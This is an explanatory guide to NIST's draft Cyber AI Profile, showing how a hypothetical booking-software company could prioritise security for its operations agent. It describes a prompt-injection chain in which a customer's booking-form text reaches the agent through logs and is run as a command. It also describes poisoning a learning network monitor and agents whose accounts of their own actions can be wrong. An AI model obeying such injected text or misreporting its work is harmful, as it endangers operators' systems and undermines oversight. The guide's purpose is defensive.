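# NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile and how to use it to secure AI agents

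## What NIST published and what it asked the public

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidelines. It is not a regulator, but many companies and public bodies base their security programmes on its documents. On 16 December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of NIST IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft describes what AI changes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. It covers three tasks: protecting an organisation's own AI systems, using AI in its cyber defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI.

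The draft Cyber AI Profile has nine authors. Megas and Cuthill work at NIST, and the other seven are from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE works with NIST at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the NIST centre where the project is based.

### The framework underneath

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published in 2024, is a voluntary list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve by whatever method it chooses. The framework groups these outcomes under six top-level Functions. Govern covers strategy, expectations and policy for cyber risk. Identify covers knowing which systems and data the organisation has and what threatens them. Protect covers safeguards, Detect covers finding attacks, Respond covers handling incidents, and Recover covers returning to normal working.

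The six Functions contain 22 Categories, which contain 106 Subcategories, each with a code. GV.RM-02, for instance, is in the risk management strategy Category (RM) of the Govern Function (GV). Its outcome is that the organisation sets, communicates and maintains statements of how much risk it will accept.

The CSF does not rank these outcomes because it has to suit organisations as different as hospitals and steel mills. A Community Profile ranks them for one sector or technology. NIST has already written such profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. The Cyber AI Profile goes through all 106 Subcategories, proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the three tasks, and adds notes where AI calls for something new. An organisation can then compare its Current Profile (the outcomes it achieves today) with its Target Profile (those it aims for) and use the proposed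 priorities to decide which gaps to close first.

The notes in the draft Cyber AI Profile supplement the CSF and assume that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. Where NIST found nothing particular to AI, the table contains only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A firm with no inventory of its computers and no plan for handling a breach needs to start with the CSF itself, because the draft does not set out a complete programme.

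The draft is otherwise intended for a very wide range of organisations. They include those that develop AI, those that use AI they built or bought, those that want AI in their security tools, and those that only want to defend themselves against attackers who have it. Use of the draft is voluntary, and an organisation may change the proposed priorities, add or drop one of the three tasks, or start with a single one.

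### All of AI, with agents as one part

The draft covers more than AI agents, though much of the recent worry is about them. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software tools that let it take actions towards a goal with little supervision. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as one or more generative AI models and the software around them, called "scaffolding", that lets a model use tools and choose among actions.

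When a customer reports that a payment page crashes, an agent that repairs software can search the company's code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass, then install the new code on the live site. A chatbot using the same model could only suggest the edit. If an outsider hides instructions in the crash report (an attack called prompt injection), the chatbot may give a bad answer, while the agent may send out a password or delete a database. Other agents manage email and calendars or shop for goods, and some work on their own for hours, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026.

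The Cyber AI Profile covers far more than AI agents. Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI because the term has meant many things at different times and the field moves quickly. They leave the Profile open to "the broadest sense of the term". A footnote quotes the definition in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate and broader guide to responsible AI, but does not adopt it. The Profile's examples of AI systems include search engines, recommendation systems, scheduling software, expert systems, large language models and, last, "automated and agentic systems". The techniques it names range from regression and fuzzy logic to reinforcement learning.

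This openness should keep the document from becoming outdated, but the scope, read literally, includes a spam filter from 2010. An organisation that wants to concentrate on its agents has to define a narrower scope itself and write it down, so that an assessor has something to check its list of systems against.

On 8 January 2026, while the draft Cyber AI Profile was still open for comment, another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a separate request for information, which contains the definition quoted above. The request covered only agents and ran until 9 March. It asked respondents to leave out general points about chatbots and the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, both of which the Cyber AI Profile covers. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarized the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. They found wide agreement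 that agents bring new security threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Citing these responses as comments on the Cyber AI Profile would be a mistake.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas and colleagues call the three tasks Focus Areas and give each a one-word name. News reports sometimes call them pillars.

Secure is about protecting the AI that an organisation uses or builds. It covers models, agents, prompts and data, their suppliers, and the other systems the AI relies on. The case for treating AI separately from other software is that its behaviour depends more on context and is harder to predict or inspect. Its faults are also harder to find and diagnose, and some are difficult to remove because they lie in the model itself or its training data.

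Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own cyber defence. AI can pick out real threats from a large volume of alerts and suggest how to respond to an attack. Megas and colleagues add that some security teams are experimenting with several agents that look for attacks together, act against them and check one another. They also want organisations to keep asking whether such tools are mature enough for the job.

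Thwart deals with attackers who use AI. The examples are personalised phishing messages with faked audio or video, malware that evades scanners that look for known patterns, and agents that carry out successive phases of an attack, from reconnaissance to data collection. According to the draft, these attacks differ from others in their speed and scale, how easy they are to launch, and how they adapt.

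Agents appear in all three Focus Areas, as systems to protect, as tools for defenders and as tools for attackers. A company that runs the software-repairing agent will find most of what it needs under Secure. The other two are also relevant because the company may buy an agent to monitor its network and may face an attacker's agent probing it.

Megas and colleagues hold that each Focus Area enables the other two. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to sort its security alerts, which falls under Defend. An attacker could mislead the model with false data, so protecting it falls under Secure. If the bank protects it well, the model can better pick out real threats, including threats to the bank's other AI systems. Under Thwart, the bank's staff might learn that attackers are using agents to try stolen passwords at great speed. They can then tighten access to their AI systems and tune the alert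 model to look for that pattern. Much of the bank's protection against such an attack would also come from the ordinary safeguards under Secure.

The text explains how Secure and Defend work together, and how Secure and Thwart do, but it has little on Defend and Thwart beyond noting that Thwart builds on the capabilities of the other two. The link between Defend and Thwart is arguably the most important of the three when an attack moves faster than human staff can.

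Cuthill said in NIST's news release that the three-way split reflects the different ways AI comes to an organisation's attention, and that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". An organisation may still address them one at a time.

### From concept paper to final version

NIST spent most of a year consulting before it published anything in the form of a profile.

| Date | Step |
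|---|---|
| February 2025 | NIST publishes a concept paper to gather views on a Community Profile for AI |
| April 2025 | First public workshop, on the benefits and difficulties of using AI and the scope of a profile |
| August and September 2025 | Three public working sessions, one for each Focus Area |
| 16 December 2025 | NIST publishes the preliminary draft and opens it for comment |
| 14 January 2026 | Second workshop, on the draft and on NIST's related work on specific security controls for AI |
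| 30 January 2026 | Comments close |

By NIST's count, more than 6,500 people joined the project's "community of interest" over that year, but the figure does not show how many of them contributed text or spoke at a session. NIST gave a preview of its account of the first workshop in a blog post, *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*. The full account, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), appeared only in August 2026, six months after comments on the draft had closed.

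The December 2025 document is a preliminary draft, the first of three stages. It shows the direction of the work and invites corrections. NIST uses the comments to write a fuller initial public draft, and the final version follows. NIST's pages are inconsistent about which stage comes next. *Comment & Save the Date Now!*, the announcement from NIST's cybersecurity centre, told readers that their feedback would shape the "next and final version". The news release said that the initial public draft would come next and was planned for 2026. The draft itself, which is the more reliable source on this, agrees with the news release.

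The draft is unfinished. Its glossary contains no terms yet, only a note that they will be added. In many places, especially under Thwart, the draft marks AI-specific references as "pending additional inputs". Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible before the final version. Anyone who cites the draft in a contract or an audit plan should name the version and its date, because a Subcategory rated priority 1 in this version may have a different rating in the next.

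The profile's name may also change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in federal documents, and NIST has since published titles such as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and does not require agencies to rewrite older documents. NIST's catalogue therefore now uses both terms.

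### The questions to reviewers

NIST welcomed comments on any part of the text and put nine specific points to reviewers, under four headings.

- On structure and topics, it asked how people expected to use the publication, what changes would make it more useful, how it would affect their practices, and whether its topics were enough to help them set priorities.
- On the Focus Areas, it asked whether the descriptions matched the ways in which organisations use AI, and which characteristics were missing.
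- On the tables, it asked about layout and file format, about the fit between the proposed priorities and existing practices and standards, about gaps, and about further guidelines and standards to cite, with reasons for each.
- On the glossary, it asked for terms to include.

NIST also asked about the document's layout, which affects how easy it is to use. The tables fill some seventy pages, with the three Focus Areas in parallel columns and a block of references in nearly every cell. NIST asked whether to keep the columns together or split them, and whether readers would prefer a spreadsheet or an entry in its online reference tool. With a spreadsheet, a security team could filter for the top priorities under Secure in a few seconds instead of reading through all 106 rows on the page.

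Megas and colleagues acknowledge that rating the Subcategories by priority is subjective and rests on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They asked how considerations specific to AI should inform each rating, and whether current practice leaves gaps that the Profile should fill. Reviewers with evidence from real incidents could argue for raising or lowering a rating.

None of the nine points mentions agents. A commenter who wanted more about agents had to raise the topic as a missing characteristic under the Focus Areas, a gap in the tables, or a term for the glossary.

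## How to read the tables and decide what to do first

Most of the draft Cyber AI Profile consists of six tables, one for each CSF Function, with a row for every Subcategory. All six have the same columns.

### What each column holds

The CSF Core column gives each outcome's code and wording, copied from CSF 2.0, and contains nothing specific to AI. The General Considerations column contains notes that apply to more than one Focus Area, so a reader who cares only about Secure still needs it. For example, the Secure cell in the row on checking identities and tying them to credentials (PR.AA-02) contains only "standard cybersecurity practices apply". In that row's General Considerations column, Megas and colleagues warn that agents may have access to data and tools that their users do not, and recommend cryptographic signing to bind each agent to its credentials.

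Secure, Defend and Thwart then have a column each. Every cell has a proposed priority, sample considerations and example references. Cells under Defend may also list "sample opportunities", which are ways to use AI to achieve the outcome. In the row on log records (PR.PS-04), the opportunity is to have AI scan logs for unusual events, and the matching consideration is that a person should confirm what it finds. Megas and colleagues describe the considerations as non-exhaustive, so a company that has done everything in a cell may still fall short of the outcome.

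The references point to documents with more detail, and a short guide announced in NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* explains how to find and use them. The general column mostly lists controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Megas and colleagues took that list unchanged from an existing mapping that covers all kinds of systems. The Focus Area columns cite work on AI, often by number alone, so these entries are of little use without the cited document open. For example, "DASF 23" is item 23 in a security framework from the data company Databricks, and codes that begin with "ATLAS" refer to MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

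In a row marked "standard cybersecurity practices apply", the outcome still matters, but the organisation's normal security work is enough, provided that it covers the AI system too. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, gives the example of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which need encrypting in the same way as other stored data. Sometimes the phrase comes with a rationale, which explains why an outcome has a high rating even though the method is ordinary. The phrase is easy to misread as "not applicable". NIST prefers to replace it in the next draft with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is harder to misread.

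### One row in full

A hypothetical company of 400 people sells booking software. Its operations team uses an AI agent that reads monitoring alerts and staff requests, runs scripts on the company's servers and changes their cloud settings, including size, network rules and who may log in. The model comes from an outside supplier. The team set the agent up in a hurry under a senior engineer's account, and it now clears most night-time alerts before anyone wakes up.

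In the Govern table, the outcome for row GV.OC-05 is that the organisation understands and communicates the "outcomes, capabilities, and services" it depends on. (The row above it, GV.OC-04, covers what outsiders depend on the organisation for.) Megas and colleagues fill in the rest of the row as follows.

- **General Considerations.** AI output is unpredictable. Users should know what a system can and cannot do, and the organisation should have guardrails and backup plans in place. Five SP 800-53 controls follow.
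- **Secure, priority 1.** The organisation identifies which business outcomes rely on AI and tells the relevant teams. Users need to understand how the AI makes decisions, how to spot its mistakes and what to do about them.
- **Defend, priority 2.** The organisation identifies which of its defences rely on AI. It protects automated defensive actions against manipulation, hallucination and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), using human checks and confidence thresholds. The cell lists no opportunities.
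- **Thwart, priority 3.** Standard cybersecurity practices apply.

For the booking company, the Secure cell raises ordinary questions. Which services would suffer if the agent stopped tonight? Does the on-call engineer still know how to resize a server by hand? Has anyone told the customer support team that an agent, rather than a person, restarts the booking system? The company could answer these questions in an afternoon and fit the answers on two pages.

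The references in this row are less helpful. The only one under Thwart, Zhao and colleagues' *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), surveys ways to explain a language model's output, which has little to do with resisting attackers. The references are examples from an unfinished literature review, so some may not fit their cells.

### What the ratings 1, 2 and 3 mean

Megas and colleagues define the three ratings by how soon an organisation should act.

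- **1, High Priority.** These outcomes are the most critical to the Focus Area. Organisations should typically address them first, as far as resources allow.
- **2, Moderate Priority.** These come next, after the outcomes with a 1.
- **3, Foundational Priority.** These are generally important to the Focus Area but may be less urgent. "Foundational" does not mean low priority, and every Subcategory should receive consideration.

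The name of the third rating causes confusion, since in ordinary English a foundation is what one builds first.

Each rating applies to only one Focus Area, so the same outcome can have different ratings. For example, choosing and tracking responses to risk (ID.RA-06) is rated 3 under Secure, 2 under Defend and 1 under Thwart, although most organisations have a single process for it. The ratings are subjective, so an organisation may change them to suit its systems and tolerance for risk.

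Planners need to estimate effort separately, because the ratings do not measure difficulty. Under Secure, giving an AI system its own identity (PR.AA-01) and mapping network traffic (ID.AM-03) are both rated 1. The booking company could create a separate account for its agent in a day. Mapping the traffic could take months, because Megas and colleagues want organisations to separate internal traffic by whether people, ordinary automated processes or AI generated it, and to track external traffic as a fourth group. They concede that it is hard to tell whether external traffic comes from a person or a bot.

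NIST may also remove the ratings. In April 2026 it said this was its preferred option for the next draft, partly because priorities differ so much between sectors and uses of AI. An organisation that uses the ratings now should write down its own reason for each priority, so that its plan still makes sense without them.

### What the counts show

Counting the ratings row by row gives the following totals. Each cell shows the number of 1s, 2s and 3s, in that order.

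| Function | Outcomes | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 / 10 / 15 | 8 / 13 / 10 | 3 / 10 / 18 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 / 7 / 8 | 5 / 7 / 9 | 6 / 9 / 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 / 7 / 8 | 7 / 11 / 4 | 9 / 8 / 5 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 4 / 5 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 1 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 / 4 / 7 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 3 / 7 / 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| **All** | **106** | **23 / 33 / 50** | **28 / 43 / 35** | **24 / 44 / 38** |

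Under Secure, more than half of the 1s are in Identify and Protect. Respond and Recover have 21 outcomes between them but only two 1s, both in Respond. Those are for finding an incident's cause (RS.AN-03) and preserving its data (RS.AN-07), while stopping an incident has a 2. This balance looks wrong for an agent that can change live servers, because the agent can do a lot of damage before an investigation begins.

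Thwart has more 1s in Protect than in any other function. They include routine jobs such as patching software (PR.PS-02) and replacing old hardware (PR.PS-03), which have a 3 under Secure. The profile ranks them higher under Thwart because attackers with AI will find neglected systems sooner. Defend has more 1s in Govern than Secure or Thwart does, because a company that lets AI take defensive actions has to decide who approves them.

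Of the 50 cells rated 3 under Secure, 47 contain only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A 3 under Secure therefore nearly always means that AI makes little difference to how an organisation achieves the outcome, which may still be urgent. NIST seems to have noticed that the ratings mix urgency with AI's effect, since one of the options it put forward in April 2026 was to replace the priorities with a scale of how far AI changes each outcome.

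The three exceptions are the changing law on AI (GV.OC-03), responsibility for what autonomous systems do (GV.RR-02) and plans for handling incidents (ID.IM-04). The last two are among the most important outcomes for anyone who runs an agent, and a reader who skips the 3s will miss both.

Six Subcategories have a 1 in all three Focus Areas. They cover identifying vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01), identifying threats (ID.RA-03), judging their likelihood and impact (ID.RA-04), general staff training (PR.AT-01), keeping logs (PR.PS-04) and finding the cause of an incident (RS.AN-03). An organisation that takes on all three Focus Areas at once could reasonably begin with these.

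### From a Current Profile to a plan

The draft supplies material for an existing CSF 2.0 planning method, which compares a Current Profile with a Target Profile. A quick-start guide from NIST (2024) explains how to create and use these profiles. The method has four main steps.

**Setting the scope** means deciding whether the profile covers a whole organisation or only part of it. NIST gives systems that use AI as one example. The guide also lists the questions of who will write, review and run the profile, and who is responsible for achieving its outcomes. The booking company could define its scope in one sentence as the operations agent, the model service behind it, the accounts and tools it uses, and every server it can change. The marketing team's chatbots are outside this scope and can have their own profile later.

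In the **Current Profile**, the company records what it does today for each Subcategory and the evidence for it. It probably has most of the answers from its existing security programme, but it has to ask each question again about the agent. For example, a company that reviews its staff's access rights every quarter may not review the agent's.

**Writing the Target Profile.** NIST suggests that an organisation copy a Community Profile as the basis for its own target, then adjust the priorities and add its own Subcategories, references or guidance. This is the main use of the draft's tables. Each target should be specific enough for the company to check whether it has met it, such as "by March the agent can restart and resize the 40 booking servers and cannot change who may log in" rather than "improve agent security".

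**Listing the gaps and planning the work.** NIST offers a spreadsheet template for recording and comparing both profiles. Each gap then needs an action, an owner, a date and a budget. In Appendix D, Megas and colleagues suggest using the priorities to explain why a gap matters, divide money and staff, choose which outcomes to assess, and tell suppliers what the organisation expects of them.

The booking company's row for access permissions (PR.AA-05) might look like this. Today the agent has a senior engineer's full administrator rights. The target is a separate account limited to named servers and four kinds of change. The gap is everything else the engineer's account can do, including deleting backups. The head of operations will create the new account within two weeks, run the agent on it for a month while noting which tasks fail, and then change the engineer's password and keys so the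 agent can no longer use that account.

### What shows that an outcome has been achieved

Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* points out that the draft gives references to consult but no specific instructions for achieving an outcome. The draft also doesn't list acceptable evidence, so the company and its assessor have to agree on what counts, preferably before the work starts.

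A written policy is the weakest evidence, because it shows only what the company intended. A list of the agent's live permissions, taken from the cloud provider, is better. It is better still to test the agent by telling it to make a forbidden change and confirming that the system blocks it. An assessor who sees all three can be fairly confident that the limits on the agent were working that day. To judge the months before, the assessor could pick 20 changes at random from the provider's log and ask to see the request and approval behind each one.

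A language model can describe its own actions fluently but wrongly, so an agent's summary of what it did last month is not evidence that it did those things, or that it did nothing else. The records should come from a system that the agent cannot edit. In its logging row (PR.PS-04), the Cyber AI Profile suggests protecting logs from tampering. It lists this only under Defend, but the advice applies to any agent with administrator rights.

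Some commenters wanted NIST to go further. NIST reports a suggestion to agree on minimum standards for telemetry (automatic records of what a system does), configuration manifests, checks on where components came from, policies on agents' privileges, and tests that a system must pass before it returns to service. An assessor could inspect or rerun every item on that list, so it is a reasonable starting point for a company that has to write its own standards.

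### The company's first ten Subcategories

The booking company cannot work on 106 outcomes at once. The table lists ten it could start with and one piece of evidence for each. The order follows the Functions and is not a ranking.

| Subcategory | Secure rating | Why it comes early | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02, roles and responsibilities | 3 | Nobody answers for what the agent does at night | A named owner with the authority to switch it off |
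| ID.AM-02, inventory of software and systems | 2 | The company cannot limit tools and keys that it does not know about | An inventory that matches the cloud provider's list of active keys |
| ID.RA-03, record of threats | 1 | The agent reads requests and can run code, so hidden instructions could become commands | A threat record that covers every source of text the agent reads |
| PR.AA-01, identities and credentials | 1 | The agent shares an engineer's account, so nobody can tell their actions apart | Log entries under the agent's own name |
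| PR.AA-05, access permissions | 1 | The agent has full administrator rights | A forbidden change that fails |
| PR.PS-05, unauthorised software | 2 | The agent can run any script | An unapproved script that the server refuses to run |
| PR.IR-01, access to networks | 2 | The agent can reach systems that it has no reason to touch | A blocked connection to the customer database |
| PR.PS-04, log records | 1 | Without logs nobody can reconstruct a change | Twenty changes traced from request to result |
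| DE.CM-09, monitoring of software and its data | 1 | The agent works while the staff sleep | A test alert that woke the on-call engineer |
| RS.MI-01, containing incidents | 2 | The agent could alter dozens of servers in minutes | A timed drill in which staff cut off its access |

Only five of the ten have a 1 under Secure, so the other five need some justification. The cell for unauthorised software (PR.PS-05) contains one of the draft's most direct warnings about agents. Megas and colleagues note that agents can sometimes run arbitrary code, and advise that in most applications organisations should restrict this ability, confine it to a sandbox, require approval and monitoring, or forbid it. Running scripts is this agent's main job, so the company has good reason to treat the row as a 1. It also has good reason to treat containment (RS.MI-01) as a 1. The draft rates containment a 2 because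 incidents started by AI can move faster than people while the methods of containing them stay the same, but that speed is a good reason to prepare early.

Responsibility (GV.RR-02) is the clearest case for overriding a rating. It has a 3 under Secure and a 1 under Defend, where the task is to assign responsibility for automated defensive actions such as blocking traffic. An agent that changes network rules to keep a website running can cause the same outage as one that changes them to stop an attack, so naming the person in charge seems equally urgent in both cases. Doing so also takes almost no effort, and the other nine items will go more smoothly once someone is responsible for them.

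The list leaves out 18 Subcategories that have a 1 under Secure. Several, such as data inventories (ID.AM-07) and managing data over its life (ID.AM-08), mostly concern the quality and origin of training data. The booking company rents its model rather than training it, so these can wait. A company that trained its own model would need them near the top of its list. The booking company would next address supplier risk (GV.SC-07) and the incident plan (ID.IM-04).

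### How copied ratings go wrong

Suppose the booking company had filtered the tables for priority 1 under Secure and worked through the 23 results. Appendix D permits this approach when it mentions addressing only the high-priority Subcategories first. The company would have made useful progress by giving the agent its own account and trimming its permissions, but it would also have spent weeks documenting training data it does not hold. The agent could still run any script on the servers it was allowed to manage, and nobody would have practised shutting it down.

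Copying another company's priorities can also create unnecessary work. A firm whose only AI tool drafts replies for staff to edit has little use for controls on running code or changing servers. If it borrowed the booking company's ten priorities, it would neglect the more likely problem of customer data leaking through the drafts (PR.DS-10).

Taking the highest rating from any of the three columns is no safer, because it makes 48 of the 106 Subcategories top priority. A plan that puts nearly half its items first is little help to a small security team.

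The most damaging mistake may be in the Current Profile, before anyone looks at a rating. Because the company reviews its engineers' access every quarter, someone could honestly mark PR.AA-05 as achieved. The agent uses a senior engineer's account, so the review covers that account, but the reviewer sees only an engineer with the rights the job requires. The spreadsheet then shows no gap, and the row's rating of 1 has no effect. To catch this, the company has to start from the agent and list which accounts it uses, what those accounts allow, and what would happen if it did the worst thing they allow. The company can then use those facts to raise or lower the draft's ratings.

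## Listing agents, their suppliers and the people responsible for them

The quarterly access review missed the booking company's agent because the agent was not listed separately. Much of the Govern and Identify tables deals with such gaps. The company has to find out which agents it runs, who answers for them, who supplies their parts and what could go wrong. It has to do this before setting any technical limits, because nobody can restrict an agent's account without knowing that an agent uses it.

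### What to list

ID.AM-02 is the outcome that an organization keeps inventories of its software, services and systems. Megas and colleagues want these to include AI models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with "their integrations and permissions". For an agent, the permissions are the most useful part of the entry, because an agent that can read one server's logs and an agent that can delete 40 servers may use the same model and code.

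Agents are harder to count than ordinary software, which has a name, a licence and a version number. An agent may consist of a page of instructions, a key to a supplier's model and a few accounts on other systems. One engineer can assemble one in an afternoon, and a tool that scans computers for installed programs may miss it. A workable rule is to write one entry for each combination of purpose and permissions. Twenty copies of an agent that do the same job under the same account can share an entry, but a copy with access to payroll needs its own. If an agent can start other agents, its entry should say so, because those agents may run with its keys.

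The same list helps a team respond to incidents. Robert Saul manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. In a speaker's abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents, he included models, training data and vector stores among the new kinds of asset that responders have to inventory. A vector store is a database that an AI system searches for relevant text. If responders don't know that a system has one, they could restore a clean copy of the model but leave an attacker's text in the store, where the model would read it again.

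Megas and colleagues say that AI systems will need new classifications when an organisation ranks its assets by importance (ID.AM-05), but they do not propose any. For agents, a simple scale would separate those that only read data, those that make changes staff can undo, and those that can do something irreversible, such as deleting backups.

### AI inside purchased software

Under Secure, the ID.AM-02 cell contains only the standard-practices phrase and an explanation that the rating is 2 because systems with embedded AI are not always easy to identify, especially when they come from a third party. For example, a supplier can add an AI assistant to a product the company already uses, and the product's name in the inventory stays the same. The assistant may run on the supplier's computers, so the company has nothing to install. An employee may also turn it on and give it access to a mailbox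 or shared drive by clicking "allow", without any purchase.

Staff also use AI tools that nobody approved, a practice known as "shadow AI". *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists it among the concerns that participants thought cybersecurity measures could help address.

Once a company has mapped its network traffic (ID.AM-03), it can use that traffic to look for unlisted AI. Megas and colleagues sort the traffic into four groups, and the group for internal AI covers tools that search the web or use the organisation's own resources. They also see value in tracking traffic to and from model registries and dataset sources, from which people download models and data, because it could reveal an attempted supply chain attack. If a server in the accounts department calls a model supplier every few minutes and has no entry in the inventory, someone has probably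 built an agent there.

This method has two weaknesses. The booking company's agent works under an engineer's account, so its traffic looks like the engineer's until it has its own identity. When AI runs inside a supplier's product, the company sees only its usual traffic to that supplier. To find such AI, the company has to ask the supplier, check which outside applications staff have connected to company accounts, and ask staff what they use. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the company adds what they report to its inventory instead of reprimanding them.

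### Who answers for an agent

In the general column for GV.RR-02, Megas and colleagues want organisations to make a human responsible for the actions of an AI system. The booking company treated this row as urgent despite its priority of 3 under Secure, compared with 1 under Defend.

There is a case for Secure's rating of 3, because Secure covers every kind of AI, including search engines and demand forecasts, most of which take no action by themselves. For those, the ordinary rule that each system has an owner is enough. But a defensive tool that blocks traffic can cut off paying customers within seconds, so someone must decide in advance who may allow that.

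The argument fails for a business agent that also acts without prior approval. The need for a named owner depends on whether a system acts or only advises, and the two Focus Areas do not divide systems that way. A Defend tool that summarises alerts for an analyst needs a named owner less urgently than an operations agent that changes who may log in. It would be better to rate GV.RR-02 as 1 for any agent that can change something without prior approval. The current ratings within Secure are also oddly ordered, because including cybersecurity in human resources practices (GV.RR-04) is rated 1, while deciding who answers for an autonomous system is rated 3.

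NIST reported that workshop participants described governance bodies drawn from several disciplines and new posts such as chief AI officer, and that questions about accountability remain open. Participants regarded human-in-the-loop processes, in which a person checks or approves what the AI does, as the current standard for AI accountability. That standard does not fit an agent that clears alerts overnight, when no one is awake to check its work. Responsibility then has to rest with whoever decided what the agent may do unsupervised.

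At the booking company, the agent's owner should be the head of operations, with a named deputy. It should not be the senior engineer whose account the agent borrowed, even though the logs now attribute every change to that engineer. Nor should it be a committee, because the on-call engineer needs one person to ring. The owner approves new permissions, keeps the inventory entry correct and explains the agent's mistakes to the rest of the company. Under GV.RR-03, Megas and colleagues want the people who manage AI systems to have enough authority and budget for the job, so the owner should be able to switch the agent off without a director's consent.

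### Why data is part of the supply chain

NIST says participants at the first workshop had already stressed the security of the AI supply chain. Seven of the draft's supply chain rows, GV.SC-01 to GV.SC-07, concern choosing and managing suppliers. In four of them, the Secure cell contains only the standard-practices phrase, sometimes with a rationale. The draft adds data to the usual concerns in managing suppliers.

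Programmers write the rules in ordinary software, but a machine learning model learns its rules from training data, so anyone who tampers with that data can change how the model behaves without touching its code. Megas and colleagues therefore advise organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware (GV.SC-01). They count all input as part of the supply chain, including what a model reads while it is in use.

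The draft Cyber AI Profile gives an example under Defend of a model that watches a network for attacks and keeps learning from each day's activity. An attacker works out how to set off its alarm and does so repeatedly while the network keeps working normally. The model learns to treat this pattern as a false alarm and stops reporting it, so the attacker can then use the pattern in a real attack. The remedy is to turn off learning during use, or to check the data before the model learns from it. The booking company's agent could be open to a similar trick if it kept notes on which alerts the staff had dismissed.

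Organisations that train models should record in their data inventories (ID.AM-07) where each dataset came from, any conditions attached to it (such as consent or a use agreement) and how the training process alters it. An unexplained change could mean that someone has poisoned the data. The booking company can postpone most of this, but it needs a short list of every source of text the agent reads and who can write to each one. Some alerts contain customers' names, so the list should also show what the agent sends to the model's supplier.

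### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with the supplier and version of each. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company with these lists can search them instead of writing to every supplier. Under GV.SC-02, Megas and colleagues recommend an AI version to improve transparency and accountability, but they do not specify its contents. The row has a priority of 3 in all three Focus Areas, so a reader who filters for high priorities will not see it. Workshop participants also suggested AI bills of materials, along with cryptographic signing and certification.

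Other rows indicate what a useful one would contain.

- **Software and hardware:** the libraries, containers and smaller services that the system uses, and the machines it runs on (GV.SC-01).
- **The model:** its name, supplier and version, when the supplier trained it, and with which settings (RS.AN-07).
- **Data:** each training dataset, its version, its source and the conditions on its use (ID.AM-07 and RS.AN-07).
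- **Instructions and settings:** the prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules in force, with version numbers (PR.PS-01, under Defend).

For an agent, the list should also name each tool the model can call, since a compromised tool can return false information or carry out a different action from the one requested. The booking company can list the tools and instructions itself, but it depends on the supplier to list the model and its training data, and it has little means of checking whether the supplier's list is complete. Even a complete list does not show that the components are safe.

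### What to ask a vendor

The supply chain rows and a few related ones lead to these questions for a company that sells a model, an agent or software containing AI.

- Which features of the product use AI, and can the customer turn them off? (ID.AM-02)
- Which other companies supply the model, the data and the computing power? (GV.SC-04)
- Where did the training data come from, and how did you train and evaluate the model? (GV.SC-06)
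- Have you tested the system against deliberate attacks, including prompt injection, and may we run our own tests before we buy? (GV.SC-06, under Defend)
- Will you tell us before you change the model? (ID.RA-07)
- If something goes wrong, whom do we call, and which records will you give us? (GV.SC-05 and GV.SC-08)
- Who owns the data that we send, and may you train on it? (GV.SC-10)

The question about model changes is easy to leave out. Megas and colleagues warn that even a small change to an AI system can create risks that nobody could predict without testing. If the supplier replaces the model, the booking company is then running a different agent with the same name and permissions.

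A company of 400 people will not get full answers to all of these questions. In the general column for GV.SC-06, Megas and colleagues want the supplier's training methods and input data to be "accessible and transparent". Many sellers of commercial models offer less than that, and a small customer usually has to accept standard terms. The questions are still worth asking, because the company can act on a refusal. GV.SC-07, which has a 1 under Secure, covers recording, assessing and monitoring the risks a supplier poses throughout the relationship. The company can write "supplier does not disclose training data" in its risk record, give the agent fewer permissions as a result, and ask again when the contract comes up for renewal.

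### Recording the threats

The record of threats (ID.RA-03) is one of the six outcomes with a 1 in all three Focus Areas. In its Secure cell, Megas and colleagues note that systems built on large language models can operate autonomously, that some can run arbitrary code, and that someone might manipulate them into doing so. They add that AI systems may behave unexpectedly when the input is unlike their training data. An agent can therefore do harm with or without an attacker, so a threat record should cover both cases.

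The booking company could describe an attack as a chain of steps. A customer types a command into the name field of a booking form, worded as an instruction to whoever maintains the server. The booking system rejects the name and writes it to an error log. The monitoring system copies the log line into an alert. The agent reads the alert, mistakes the customer's text for part of its task and runs the command. The attacker never needed a password, and each system before the agent worked as its designers intended.

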